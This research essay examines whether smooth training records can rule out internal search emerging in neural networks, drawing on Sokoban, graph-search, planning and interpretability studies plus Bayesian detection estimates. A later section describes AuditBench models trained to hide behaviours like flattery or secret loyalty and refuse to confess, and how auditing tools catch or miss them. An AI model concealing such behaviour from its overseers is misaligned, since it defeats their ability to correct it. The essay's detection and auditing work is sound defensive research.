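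### Graph search in small transformers

Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers on a task with a clear search problem in every example. The input lists the one-way connections of a graph in random order, followed by a start and a goal. The network must output the next node on a path to the goal, in one pass and without writing out any steps. (That last condition excludes Ma and Sojoudi's depth-first search, which ran in text.)

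The trained networks used what the researchers call path merging. For each node, the network stores a set of nodes reachable from it. If node 3 is in node 1's set and node 5 is in node 3's set, the next layer can add node 5 to node 1's set. The network does this for all nodes at once, and the distance the sets cover can roughly double at each layer. The researchers identified path merging by changing individual inputs and attention weights and reconstructing which operations affected the answer. It explained almost all the examples they tested in the trained networks, and they didn't find it in an untrained one.

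Whether a network learned to search depended on the training data. In ordinary random graphs the goal is usually one or two steps away, and networks trained on them failed on longer searches, even at lengths that had occasionally appeared in training. The researchers then built a "balanced" set with equal numbers of short and long searches and no useful shortcuts. Networks trained on this set were nearly perfect. One trained on searches of up to 12 steps also solved searches of 13 and 14 steps, but no longer ones.

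*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) explains a similar effect mathematically. The task is to decide which nodes of a graph are connected. A simplified transformer with L layers can solve this for graphs whose connected nodes are at most 3^L steps apart, or 27 steps for three layers. Training on graphs within that limit favors the algorithm, while training on graphs beyond it favors a heuristic that counts each node's connections. Adding harder examples can therefore make a network less likely to learn the general method.

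The ordinary loss curve showed the change in this case. In Saparov and colleagues' runs, the loss first settled near 1, which corresponds to a probability of about 37% for the correct answer. The networks may have been guessing among the start node's neighbours. Some runs later reached the full solution, after widely varying amounts of training. Larger networks reached the first level sooner but did not reliably reach the solution sooner. With bigger graphs, the share of random initialisations that ever led to the solution fell close to zero.

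The pattern predicted by the coordination argument appears here in a network whose search mechanism researchers have identified. It is harder to judge how abrupt the final drop was. The researchers recorded the loss every 262,000 examples but smoothed the test curves over 81 readings, or about 21 million examples, so a much faster drop would look that wide on the graph.

The researchers had balanced the data to remove other ways of lowering the loss, so a network that didn't search could hardly do better than guess. A drop in the loss was therefore a good sign of search, but few developers train on data like that.

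### Planning in language models

Language models are a closer match for a system such as Scientist AI, because much of their training is predicting text. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for planning that a model does not write out. They asked models to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" rather than "a", a model must already represent the word "accountant".

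Researchers tested whether Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters could choose between "a" and "an" to fit the word that came next. The two smallest models always chose "a", the largest chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time, and those in between improved smoothly with size. Suppressing the internal features for the planned word made the models do worse, but only on sentences that needed "an". Since "a" is much more common, planning helped in a minority of cases and would have little effect on average accuracy. On rhyming couplets, even the larger models seldom planned far ahead.

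*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that Gemma-2-2B planned on some programming tasks and improvised on others. The model could already plan before instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. This suggests that training to predict text can be enough to produce some planning.

"Planning" in these studies means only that the model represents a later word and that this representation influences the words before it. This is weaker than internal search, because a model could represent "accountant" without considering any alternative. The Gemma study did find cases in which the model chose wrongly between competing plans, which is closer to search.

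In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) show how easily a probe can mislead. They tested three families of models on couplets and trained probes to read the coming rhyme at the end of the first line. The signal grew with model size in all three families. They then replaced the activations at that point with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme, up to 63% of the time. The other models' rhymes hardly changed, because those models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line while writing the second. The score of such a probe could therefore rise during training, quickly or slowly, without the model using the information the probe reads.

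These studies compare finished models of different sizes. A smooth increase in planning with model size doesn't show that planning grew smoothly as any one model trained. As of December 2026, no published study seems to have followed planning through a language model's checkpoints.

The closest comparison concerns a simpler skill than search. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) examined how OLMo-2 models use labelled examples in a prompt. At the earliest checkpoint, the models could already copy a label that occurred repeatedly. They later learned to withhold a label when every label had occurred only once, and last to retrieve a label by its class. In the model with 1 billion parameters, the share of prompts that wrongly received a label fell from 60% at one checkpoint to 13% at the next. The drop could have been gradual, because the two checkpoints were 524 billion tokens apart,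 about 13% of the run. The abilities appeared in order, as in staged assembly, but whether each appeared suddenly is unknown.

### How representative the cases are

Only the two Sokoban studies measured the internal parts of a search mechanism during training, and both used DRC networks. These networks are designed to run the same layers repeatedly and keep a grid that matches the board, whereas an ordinary transformer would have to learn the repetition and the map or do without them. Fewer weak parts should mean a shorter plateau, so search may have formed earlier and more easily in these networks than it would elsewhere. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network of a more standard design, but they did not trace how it formed.

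The tasks are also unusual. Researchers chose Sokoban, chess puzzles and graph problems because these tasks reward looking ahead, and they looked for kinds of search they already knew how to recognise. An agent that can't plan fails many Sokoban levels, so training rewards search from early on. A network trained on ordinary text can lower its loss for a long time by learning grammar, facts and style. Search may help with only a small share of its predictions, if any, so it could form much later than in Sokoban, in smaller pieces, or not at all.

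The Sokoban agents are still useful as positive controls for a detection method. If a developer's measurements can't detect the plans forming in a DRC network, there is little reason to trust them on a language model. Passing this test would be weaker evidence than failing it, because the plans in a DRC network are among the easiest to read that researchers have found.

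## Finding what a smooth record leaves out

Step 2 of the inference is that the training record would have shown a transition if one had occurred. To check this, a developer has to ask what the measurements average over, how far apart the checkpoints are, whether anyone looked inside the network, and which inputs and stages of training the record covers. Gaps in the record usually leave some sign, and a developer who kept the checkpoints can close several of them after training.

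### Averages over all the data

Suppose a network learns to search, which lowers its loss by 2 nats on one test token in a thousand and changes nothing else. The average loss falls by 0.001 × 2 = 0.002 nats.

Such a small fall is hard to see because the loss varies so much from token to token. If its standard deviation is 3 nats, the average over n tokens has a standard error of 3/√n. For the fall to equal five standard errors, the developer needs

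n = (5 × 3 / 0.002)² ≈ 56 million tokens

On the affected tokens alone, the loss falls by the full 2 nats, so the developer needs only

n = (5 × 3 / 2)² ≈ 56 tokens

These figures assume that the tokens are independent and that the developer knows the earlier loss exactly. Tokens from the same document tend to be easy or hard together, so the real numbers would be higher. A developer who has to estimate the earlier loss from a separate sample needs twice as many tokens in each sample. Testing every checkpoint on the same tokens greatly reduces the number needed, because the differences between tokens then cancel out. In this example, about 25,000 tokens would be enough, since no other token's loss changes.

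In real training the other tokens' losses also change, and a larger sample doesn't fix that. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) tested Pythia 160M, a small language model, on a fixed sample of text, and its loss fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. At that average rate, the loss falls by 0.002 in 17 steps. Even an exact measurement of the aggregate loss could not distinguish a fall of that size caused by the arrival of search from 17 steps of ordinary progress.

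The remedy is to plot the loss separately for the inputs on which search should help, such as the mazes where the turn rule fails. If those curves move at different times from the average, the average doesn't show when the loss on those inputs changed.

### The quanta hypothesis

Some researchers think smooth loss curves consist largely of hidden steps. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that networks acquire knowledge and skills in discrete chunks, called quanta, and learn the most frequently used ones first. If the frequencies follow a power law, with a few quanta used very often and many others used increasingly rarely, the steps add up to a smooth decline in the loss. The hypothesis fitted their toy datasets, but for large language models they found only tentative evidence that the frequencies follow the right power law.

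In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026), a network learned 64 tasks, some much more common than others. Each task was to determine whether a particular pair of bits contained an odd number of ones. The loss on each task dropped sharply at its own time, and the common tasks mostly came first. The drop in the weighted average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the drop in the median task.

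In a second experiment, each of 32 tasks combined a private odd-or-even question with one that several tasks shared. The task's answer was 0 if both came out odd and 1 otherwise. A network that has learned only one of the two questions knows the task's answer when that one comes out even, which is half the time, and has to guess otherwise, so its loss should be half a bit. On the task that Minniti and colleagues highlight, the loss paused near that level and then dropped again when the network learned the shared question. They warn that a single jump on a task can't show whether one computation formed or several formed together.

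Ordinary text seems to produce a similar pattern. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens and followed its loss on individual test tokens. A token's loss typically stayed high, fell over a limited stretch of training and then levelled off, while the average loss followed a smooth power law. The loss on a given token tended to fall at about the same time in runs with different random seeds.

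The timing also helped with training. In a smaller model, the researchers gave more weight to texts with many tokens that the model was due to learn between steps 2,000 and 3,800, and the test loss fell 11% faster. The step-like improvements are therefore unlikely to be only noise. However, Wang and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to every token, and an S-shape is a "transition" only in the loosest sense. Their results are much stronger evidence that tokens improve at different times than that each improvement is sudden.

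### Splitting the loss with POLCA

Following individual tokens may still not be enough, because one token can depend on several skills that the network learns at different times. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) therefore splits the loss both by token and by direction in weight space. A direction is a fixed combination of changes to many weights. The method, called POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), has four steps.

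1. At regular points in training, find the direction along which the loss curves most strongly, leaving out directions already chosen. Afterwards, discard any direction along which the average loss rose over the whole run, since these mostly reflect the weights swinging back and forth.
2. For each token and direction, multiply the slope of the token's loss along that direction by the distance the weights moved along it, and add a correction for curvature. This gives the part of the loss change that came from that direction. Adding up these parts over training gives one curve for each token and direction.
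3. For each direction, group the tokens whose curves have similar shapes, and leave out tokens that fit no group.
4. Find the point where each group's curves accelerate most. The group has a hidden breakthrough if this point comes after the ordinary loss has flattened out.

Directions matter because their effects on a token's loss can cancel. If movement in one direction lowers the loss by 0.40 while movement in another raises it by 0.35 (invented numbers), the loss falls by only 0.05 and its curve looks almost flat.

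The researchers first tried POLCA on a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. They knew to look for skills for handling each digit position and for carrying a 1 from the previous position. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions fairly well but did not separate the carries, which POLCA was able to do.

| Curves used for grouping | Share of carries in the purest group | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
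| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary loss of each token | 51.4% | 0% |
| Loss changes due to single weights | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90.2% | 3.1% |
| POLCA | 97.3% | 35.5% |

They then trained a model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia and followed 12,600 test tokens. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description, such as places where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence. Several groups changed suddenly along a direction while their ordinary loss curves stayed smooth. In one case, noun phrases that rename the noun before them (as in "Paris, the capital of France") moved in the opposite direction from phrases that look similar but do something else, such as items in a list.

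This is good evidence that a loss curve, even a single token's, can conceal distinct skills, but weaker evidence that the skills formed suddenly. Even a gradual curve has a point of greatest acceleration, and the definition of a hidden breakthrough sets no minimum size. For each direction, Kangaslahti and colleagues also dropped the tokens whose loss rose along it, which removed nearly half of the tokens in the addition experiment. With random directions, they found the carries almost as well but very few hidden breakthroughs, so the 35.5% depends heavily on how they chose the directions.

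Movement along one direction can cancel a jump along another. The network's behaviour on that token then doesn't jump, although something inside the network may have reorganised.

With POLCA, a developer can look for search without guessing in advance which inputs it will affect. The developer would still have to work out whether a group of tokens had improved because of search or for some other reason. The method also needs very frequent checkpoints. The researchers measured the addition model every 20 steps and the Wikipedia model every 200, and they say that measuring this often may be infeasible for larger models.

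Looking more closely doesn't always uncover a jump. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) examined how language models represent numbers, using a probe and a direct measure of periodic patterns in the representations. Both measures rose smoothly from the start of pretraining. Results for transformers trained only on addition varied more. With one random seed and the AdamW optimizer, accuracy on new three-digit problems jumped after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens, but with another seed the network never learned to solve new problems. A record from one run therefore may not show what will happen in another run of the same design.

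### Gaps between checkpoints

Checkpoints that are too far apart usually hide how fast the network changed but still reveal the change, because it persists in later checkpoints. The sign that they are too far apart is that most of a measure's total change occurs between two neighbouring checkpoints or before the first one.

The Sokoban agent that Taufeeque and colleagues studied had its selector in place by 19 million steps of a 2-billion-step run. With a hundred evenly spaced checkpoints, the first would have come at 20 million steps. All of them would have contained the finished pattern, and a plot of the combined measure would have been flat.

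Logarithmic spacing puts each checkpoint a fixed percentage later than the one before. If the first of 100 checkpoints is at step 1,000 and the last is at step 2 billion, each comes about 16% later than the previous one.

| Schedule | Checkpoints between 10 and 19 million steps | Checkpoints in the second half of training | Longest gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 even | 0 | 50 | 20 million steps |
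| 100 logarithmic | 5 | 5 | 273 million steps |
| 50 even and 50 logarithmic | 2 | 27 | 40 million steps |

Logarithmic spacing would have caught the Sokoban selector forming, but it leaves long gaps later in training. That is a serious weakness if a network rarely uses search, because the quanta hypothesis predicts that it will learn rarely used skills late. Combining the two schedules seems the safest choice if nobody knows when search would form.

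Each Pythia model comes with 154 checkpoints: one from before training, ten at logarithmic intervals up to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. But a 200-step change at a random time after step 1,000 has an 80% chance of falling entirely between two checkpoints. To guarantee five readings during such a change, the developer would need a checkpoint every 40 steps.

Widely spaced checkpoints can hide a temporary change completely. Dahiya and Blondin tested Pythia on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". They recorded which of the two names the model gave a higher probability, so random guessing would score 50%. At step 2,000, Pythia 160M scored only 31.7%. It soon recovered and eventually got nearly all of the sentences right, while its loss on ordinary text fell throughout. A developer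 who saved a checkpoint every 10,000 steps would probably have missed the dip.

The cause seems to have been two mechanisms forming at different times. Some attention heads already copied the repeated name, "John", into the prediction. Replacing their outputs with average ones made the model favour the right name more. Another head, which suppresses the repeated name in the finished model, put less than 1% of its attention on that name at the low point. Copying this head's final weights into the early checkpoint produced 35 to 68% of the total improvement the model would make by the end of training, depending on model size.

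A network that learns search in stages could show similar dips. If it can propose routes before it can reject blocked ones, it might temporarily do worse on some mazes than it did with a simple turn rule. A fall below chance accuracy on one kind of input is therefore worth investigating, even when average accuracy is improving.

A developer who finds a suspicious gap between checkpoints can train the model again and save more often. Dahiya and Blondin located the dip more precisely by training a separate model with checkpoints every 50 steps. The low point came at step 2,850 in that model, rather than 2,000 as in the first run, so a second run can show how long a change takes but not exactly when it happened in the first. Restarting from the last checkpoint before the gap, with the same data in the same order, should match the original run more closely.

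### Structure that forms before the loss falls

The loss can also stay nearly flat while useful parts form inside the network. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on ten textbook problems, including binary addition and multiplication, several graph problems, and finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum. Their 18,544 training runs used very different amounts of computing power. On six problems, the best loss hardly improved over a wide range of computing power and then fell abruptly. The loss also fell abruptly within single runs. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain these drops, because the loss is a continuous measure.

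The researchers then trained probes to read the intermediate results that a standard algorithm would compute. For the addition task, these included the carry bit and the next digit of the first number. For breadth-first search, which visits the nodes of a graph in order of their distance from the start, they included the queue, the list of nodes still to be visited. The probes could read several of these results before the loss began to fall. Naidu and colleagues call these early results "quiet features".

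To test whether the network used these features, the study compared the effect of removing each one from the activations with the effect of removing a random direction. The table gives the difference in accuracy between the two removals.

| Task | Feature removed | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addition, 16 bits | Carry | −41.2 |
| Addition, 32 bits | Carry | −50.4 |
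| Addition, 64 bits | Carry | −75.1 |
| Addition, 16 bits | Digit of the first number | 0 |
| Addition, 32 bits | Digit of the first number | −92.7 |
| Addition, 64 bits | Digit of the first number | −6.4 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | Carry | −20.3 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | Digit of the first number | −0.05 |
| Largest sum, 64 numbers | Whether the previous number is negative | −4.1 |
| Breadth-first search, 11 nodes | Queue | −43.6 |

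Most of the features clearly matter, though two had almost no effect. But these tests used networks that could already do the task. For the plateau, the probes show only that the information was present. Many features also became harder to read again in the runs with the most computing power, which may mean that those networks had switched to a different representation.

In breadth-first search, the network visits nodes in a fixed order and doesn't compare outcomes, so this isn't internal search as defined earlier. The result for the queue is still relevant because a network that searches internally may need a similar list of untried options.

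Naidu and colleagues suggest that the loss stays flat because having some of the required parts doesn't prevent errors. This fits the product model, in which the parts grow for a long time before the loss visibly falls. A flat loss is therefore weak evidence that no parts of a search mechanism are forming, and better evidence that the parts don't yet work together, at least on the tested inputs.

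Probing the network at every checkpoint, with an untrained network as a comparison, can reveal parts that a smooth record leaves out. Removing the features that the probes detect at several checkpoints would then show when the network began to rely on them.

### Changes in the learning coefficient

Probes work only for parts that someone has thought to look for. The local learning coefficient avoids this limitation. It measures how quickly the region of nearby weights with almost the same loss shrinks as the permitted difference in loss gets smaller. Roughly,

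volume of the region ≈ constant × ε^λ

where ε is the permitted difference and λ is the coefficient. If λ is 2, halving ε cuts the volume to a quarter. If λ is 10, it cuts the volume to about a thousandth.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated λ throughout the training of two small transformers and marked a stage boundary wherever the estimate levelled off. They then used other measurements to find what changed in each stage. Their two-layer language model, with about 3 million parameters, went through these stages before a final one in which they found no significant change.

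| Training steps | Main change |
| --- | --- |
| 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current one alone |
| 900–6,500 | Learns common short sequences and begins to use position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads form |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |

During the second stage, the heads that would later make up the induction circuit began to write to and read from the same part of the network's activations. This happened before the researchers could measure any change in the network's outputs or attention patterns. So even when a circuit's completion looks abrupt from outside, the circuit may have started forming earlier.

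The other transformer, which learned regression from examples in its input, had four boundaries, only two of which were plain in the ordinary loss. One of the less visible ones came at 126,000 steps, partway through the collapse of the model's normalisation weights. The choice of internal measure also mattered, since standard measures of the loss's curvature revealed only one of the four boundaries.

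The method repeatedly found similar stages in networks trained with different random seeds, which suggests the stages are real. Their exact boundaries depend on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, and whether the researchers plot λ against steps or the logarithm of steps. Hoogland and colleagues also expect only large changes, such as the onset of in-context learning, to produce separate stages, so a small planner could form without changing λ noticeably. When λ does change, researchers still have to identify the cause.

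### Inputs that nobody tested

Even frequent checkpoints and internal measurements can miss a change if the test data contain no inputs affected by it. Between 40,000 and 320,000 steps, the regression transformer's predictions for typical inputs continued to improve, while its in-context learning got worse for sequences with unusually large inputs. The researchers found this only because they tested such sequences separately.

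The finished Sokoban agent shows how much the choice of test matters when looking for search. Taufeeque and colleagues compared its solve rates with and without six extra thinking steps.

| Levels | No extra time | Six thinking steps | Gain (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 99.3% | 99.7% | 0.4 |
| Medium | 76.6% | 81.3% | 4.7 |
| Hard | 42.8% | 49.7% | 6.9 |

The agent solves almost all unfiltered levels without extra thinking, so extra thinking has little room to help. A developer who tracked the gain from extra thinking only on those levels could easily conclude that the agent doesn't plan. A score close to 100% on the whole test set is therefore a sign that the set needs harder inputs.

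Random sampling is a poor way to find rare inputs. If a network uses search on one input in 10,000, a random test set of 1,000 inputs has a 90% chance of containing none of them. A test set needs about 30,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Collecting 56 of them, the number in the earlier calculation, takes about 560,000 inputs on average, and the developer would still have to recognise them.

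A better test uses inputs on which a heuristic and a search would give different answers. A developer who thinks of a new test after training can still run it on the saved checkpoints, which is a good reason to keep more of them than the planned measurements require. But such tests cover only the kinds of search that someone has imagined, and a network might plan in a domain that nobody thought to include.

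### Stages of training outside the record

After a language model has learned to predict text, its developers usually fine-tune it to follow instructions or train it with rewards. A smooth loss curve from the first stage is no evidence about what happened in later stages. This matters especially for search, because the Sokoban agents learned to plan through reinforcement learning, which often comes late in a language model's training.

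Later training might also need to add very little, because the last missing part can form quickly when the others already work. In *Convergent Evolution*, two models with 300 million parameters learned addition during fine-tuning, and the one that had formed well-organised number representations in pretraining learned faster. Those representations had formed smoothly. Similarly, a model could gradually acquire a predictor and an evaluator while learning to predict text, then connect them during a short period of fine-tuning with no saved checkpoints.

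The same tests should run through every stage of training, because a text-prediction loss and a reward are different quantities and their curves can't simply be joined. An easy way to check that the record is complete at the end is to compare the weights of its last checkpoint with those of the network in use. If developers keep updating the network after release, the record has to continue too.

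## Working out how much a smooth record rules out

A smooth training record should usually lower the probability that a network contains search. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows by how much. The inputs below are illustrative because nobody has measured them for a real system.

### From 20% to 14%

Suppose a developer starts with a 20% probability that training produced internal search. If search forms, it has a 70% chance of forming abruptly, and an abrupt formation has a 60% chance of being visible in the record. Suppose also that 90% of networks without search have smooth records, while the other 10% show an unrelated jump.

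In 1,000 such runs, 200 produce search. The record catches 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of these and misses the other 116. Of the 800 search-free runs, 720 look smooth. After a smooth record, the probability of search is therefore

116 / (116 + 720) ≈ 14%

If the record showed every abrupt formation, the 60 gradual ones would still look smooth, and the probability would be 60 / (60 + 720), or about 7.7%. For the probability to fall to 1%, only about 7 of the 200 could look smooth. Even with perfect detection, search would have to form gradually in at most about 3.6% of the cases where it forms.

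| Chance that search, if it forms, forms abruptly | Record catches 60% of abrupt formations | Record catches 90% | Record catches all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 16.3% | 13.3% | 12.2% |
| 70% | 13.9% | 9.3% | 7.7% |
| 90% | 11.3% | 5.0% | 2.7% |
| 100% | 10.0% | 2.7% | 0% |

The starting probability matters too. With the original inputs, a smooth record lowers 50% to 39%, and 5% to 3.3%.

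The calculation assumes that the record always looks smooth when it misses search. But networks that search could also have unrelated jumps. If such jumps are as common in them as in search-free networks, the 10% cancels out, and the two main results become 12.7% and 7.0%.

All this assumes a fairly good record. Barez and colleagues write that a flat derivative of the aggregate loss is not evidence that no transition occurred. That is slightly too strong, because a flat derivative is weak evidence if the loss would have shown even a few transitions. But if only 5% of abrupt formations show up in the loss, a smooth curve lowers a 20% probability of abrupt formation to 19.4%, again assuming that unrelated jumps are equally common.

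### Why better instruments don't remove doubt about step 1

The last column of the table shows the limit of what measurement can do, because even a perfect record of training would contain no jump if search formed gradually.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe the same problem in estimates of catastrophic risk. When a report puts the probability of a catastrophe X at one in a billion, it really gives the probability of X if the report's argument A is sound. The full probability is

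P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The total chance of catastrophe is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

Suppose a developer with perfect detection is 90% sure that search can form only abruptly. If that claim is true, a smooth record means there is no search. If it is false and search forms gradually, a smooth record leaves the probability of search at 20%. The overall probability of search is then roughly 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 20% = 2%. The exact figure is about 2.4%, because a smooth record is itself slight evidence against the claim. Better instruments can't reduce this remaining probability, because it comes entirely from doubt about whether search can form only abruptly.

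Ord and colleagues note that such doubt matters mainly when the claimed probability is very low. A developer who only needs to show that the probability is below 15% can mostly ignore a small doubt about step 1, but one who claims 1% or less can't. Ord and colleagues also answer the objection that some doubt always remains by noting that a second, independent argument reduces it, because both arguments would have to fail. For search, the second argument could be a test of the finished network that works regardless of how the search formed.

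### Estimating the detection rate with positive controls

The developer can measure the detection rate with positive controls. These are "sister" networks that are known to search and are similar to the original network in design and training. The developer can confirm that they search by editing their plans, as Taufeeque and colleagues and others did with Sokoban agents. A colleague then mixes the sister networks' training records with records from search-free networks, removes the labels, and cuts each record down to the measurements and checkpoints that exist for the original network. The developer applies the same method to every record, using a definition of a jump fixed in advance.

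The search-free networks are necessary because even a method that flags every record would find all the networks that search. They also provide an estimate of the 90% in the calculation.

If the method flags all 20 networks that search, its miss rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. A method that misses 14% of such networks would flag all 20 about 5% of the time, since 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05. One miss in 20 raises the upper limit to about 22%. Lowering the limit to 5% takes 59 detections in 59, and lowering it to 1% takes 299 in 299.

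How much this helps depends on how the controls acquired search. If they all acquired it abruptly, the test covers only step 2. With a miss rate of 14% and the other inputs unchanged, a smooth record then lowers the probability from 20% to 9.9%. If the controls instead fairly represent all the ways search could have formed in the original network, including gradual ones, any gradual formation that looked smooth would have counted as a miss. The 14% limit then covers steps 1 and 2 together, and the probability falls to 3.7%. Under the same assumption, lowering it to 1% would require detecting search in all of 81 controls.

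A representative set of controls would therefore be very valuable, but hard to assemble. The easiest way to make sister networks is to repeat one training run with different random starting weights. But Taufeeque and colleagues found the same planning mechanism in all five Sokoban networks they examined, so twenty such networks might all form search in nearly the same way.

Ecologists face a similar problem when deciding whether an invasive species is gone. *Invasive species eradication* describes how they use Bayes' theorem to combine the prior probability of absence with the sensitivity and specificity of their surveys. They define sensitivity for a "design prevalence", the level of presence that a survey should be able to detect. A detection rate for search likewise depends on how often the network uses search. A method that finds search used on one input in ten may miss search used on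 one in ten thousand, so the developer should state which frequency the controls represent.

### The closest published tests

As of December 2026, there seems to be no published blind test of whether training records reveal search. The closest is Du and Chung's *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026). They gave AI agents the trained Sokoban network from Bush and colleagues' study and asked whether such networks form internal plans. The agents had no internet access and did not receive the original findings, which the researchers had divided into 11 parts.

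The best system, a simulated research community called Station, recovered an average of 75.8% of the findings over three runs. The other systems recovered between 6% and 19%, although they used the same models and had about the same amount of time for experiments. They seem to have done badly partly because they chose unsuitable things to probe for early on, which hindered their later work. Even Station did not discover that the network plans in both directions.

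This shows that two investigations of the same network, with the same access to its weights, can reach very different results. But it doesn't measure a detection rate. Du and Chung used only one network that searches and none that don't, told the agents what to look for, and supplied a finished network instead of a training record. The models' training data may also have covered the original study, though the other systems' low scores suggest that this alone didn't help much.

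In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested many more networks, but for hidden behaviours instead of search. They trained 56 language models, each to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to confess it. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, the guesses included the right answer in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best extra tool, which used a second model to write varied openings for the model being questioned to continue.

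Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs when they had used documents describing the behaviour. It helped much less when they had used example conversations, and its advantage largely disappeared once they had trained the model more strongly not to confess. A developer who tested the tool only on the first type of model would have greatly overestimated it. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced good clues that the investigator failed to use. A blind test should therefore cover both the measurements and whoever interprets them.

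### Why planted search may be easier to find

The most reliable way to get a neural network to search is to train it on a task that requires search, as Saparov and colleagues did with graph problems. If a language model learns to search without such training, search might help with far fewer of its predictions, so the same method could detect it much less often.

Planting can also leave traces of its own. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models that researchers had trained on narrow data to give them a known property. It compared each model's activations on the first few words of unrelated web text before and after this training. An AI investigator that received the differences identified the general purpose of the training more than twice as well as one that could only question the models. Mixing unrelated text into the training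 data removed most of the trace, but sometimes weakened the planted property.

Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports a cruder trace. (A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a trait so they can study it.) In 18,584 pieces of text from some of the smaller *AuditBench* models, 15.2% mentioned the fictional AI system or company in the planted documents, often for no reason. Commenters disputed the post's broader claim that planting had damaged the models. One of the *AuditBench* researchers replied that their main results used a different set of models, and that an altered chat format probably explained some of the faults. The leaks are harder to dismiss, but search that arose on its own would have no planted documents to leak.

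Planting a habit can damage a model in ways that make it harder to read. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compared 19 small models with planted habits. The more of its original general knowledge a model kept, the better a simple tool for reading its activations revealed the habit (a correlation of 0.76). So we can't safely assume that controls give an upper limit on the detection rate. For search, though, I think the first problem, its frequency in the data, will usually matter most.

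A developer could write a search algorithm directly into a network's weights instead of training it. The developer would then know that the network searches, but not whether the method works on ordinary networks. According to *InterpBench* (2024), transformers compiled from programs have mostly zero weights and activations and don't store features in superposition. *InterpBench* instead trains networks to follow a known circuit while keeping their weights closer to those of ordinary ones. These networks still aren't enough for testing the method on training records, because the search also has to form in a realistic way. A better control would mix problems that need search into ordinary training data from the first step, about as often as they would occur naturally.

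### No jump and no rise

A curve without a jump can still rise, and a smooth rise can be evidence of search if the measure responds specifically to search, as do the gain from extra thinking time and the accuracy of a probe for the network's plan. A smooth improvement in aggregate loss is much weaker evidence, because the loss falls for many reasons.

Suppose that at six evenly spaced checkpoints, extra thinking time raises the share of puzzles a network solves by 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 percentage points. The curve has no jump, so a developer could truthfully record "no transition". But the rise is evidence for search, whether it is sudden or gradual. A gain of zero at all six checkpoints would have been evidence against search.

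The rhyme probes of Ma and Rui show how a plan can become more readable without an obvious jump, although they compared model sizes, not training steps. In the Gemma-3 family, probes read the rhyme better at the end of the first line than just after the second line began, and this advantage grew steadily with model size, from 0.11 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also tried the probes on ordinary text, where the models had no rhyme to plan. The probes did no better than guessing from word frequencies when predicting eight words or word pieces ahead, so the signal in couplets didn't come just from a general ability to predict text.

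A rise still does not prove search, because a network may not use the information that a probe reads, and it can look ahead without comparing alternatives. The best measures therefore include an intervention, such as editing the plan.

Even an imperfect measure can be useful. Suppose a search-specific measure is above zero at the end of training in 80% of networks that search, regardless of how the search formed, and in 5% of networks that don't.

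| Evidence | Probability of search, starting from 20% |
| --- | --- |
| Smooth record only | 14% |
| Smooth record with perfect detection of jumps | 7.7% |
| Search-specific measure at zero | 5.0% |
| Search-specific measure at zero and smooth record | 3.3% |
| Search-specific measure above zero and smooth record | 72% |

With these numbers, a reading of zero on the search-specific measure rules out more than a perfect jump detector that finds nothing, because the measure can also detect search that formed gradually. The two combined figures assume that the methods fail independently, which is doubtful because both could miss search that helps with very few inputs.

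The developer doesn't need a training record to find that the measure is at zero. Testing the finished network is enough.

### What the training history still adds

The training history can show that a measure of search rose and later fell to zero. Perhaps the network learned to search and then found a better method, or perhaps it still searches but represents its plans in a form the probe can no longer read. The final zero is therefore weaker evidence against search than it would be if the measure had never risen.

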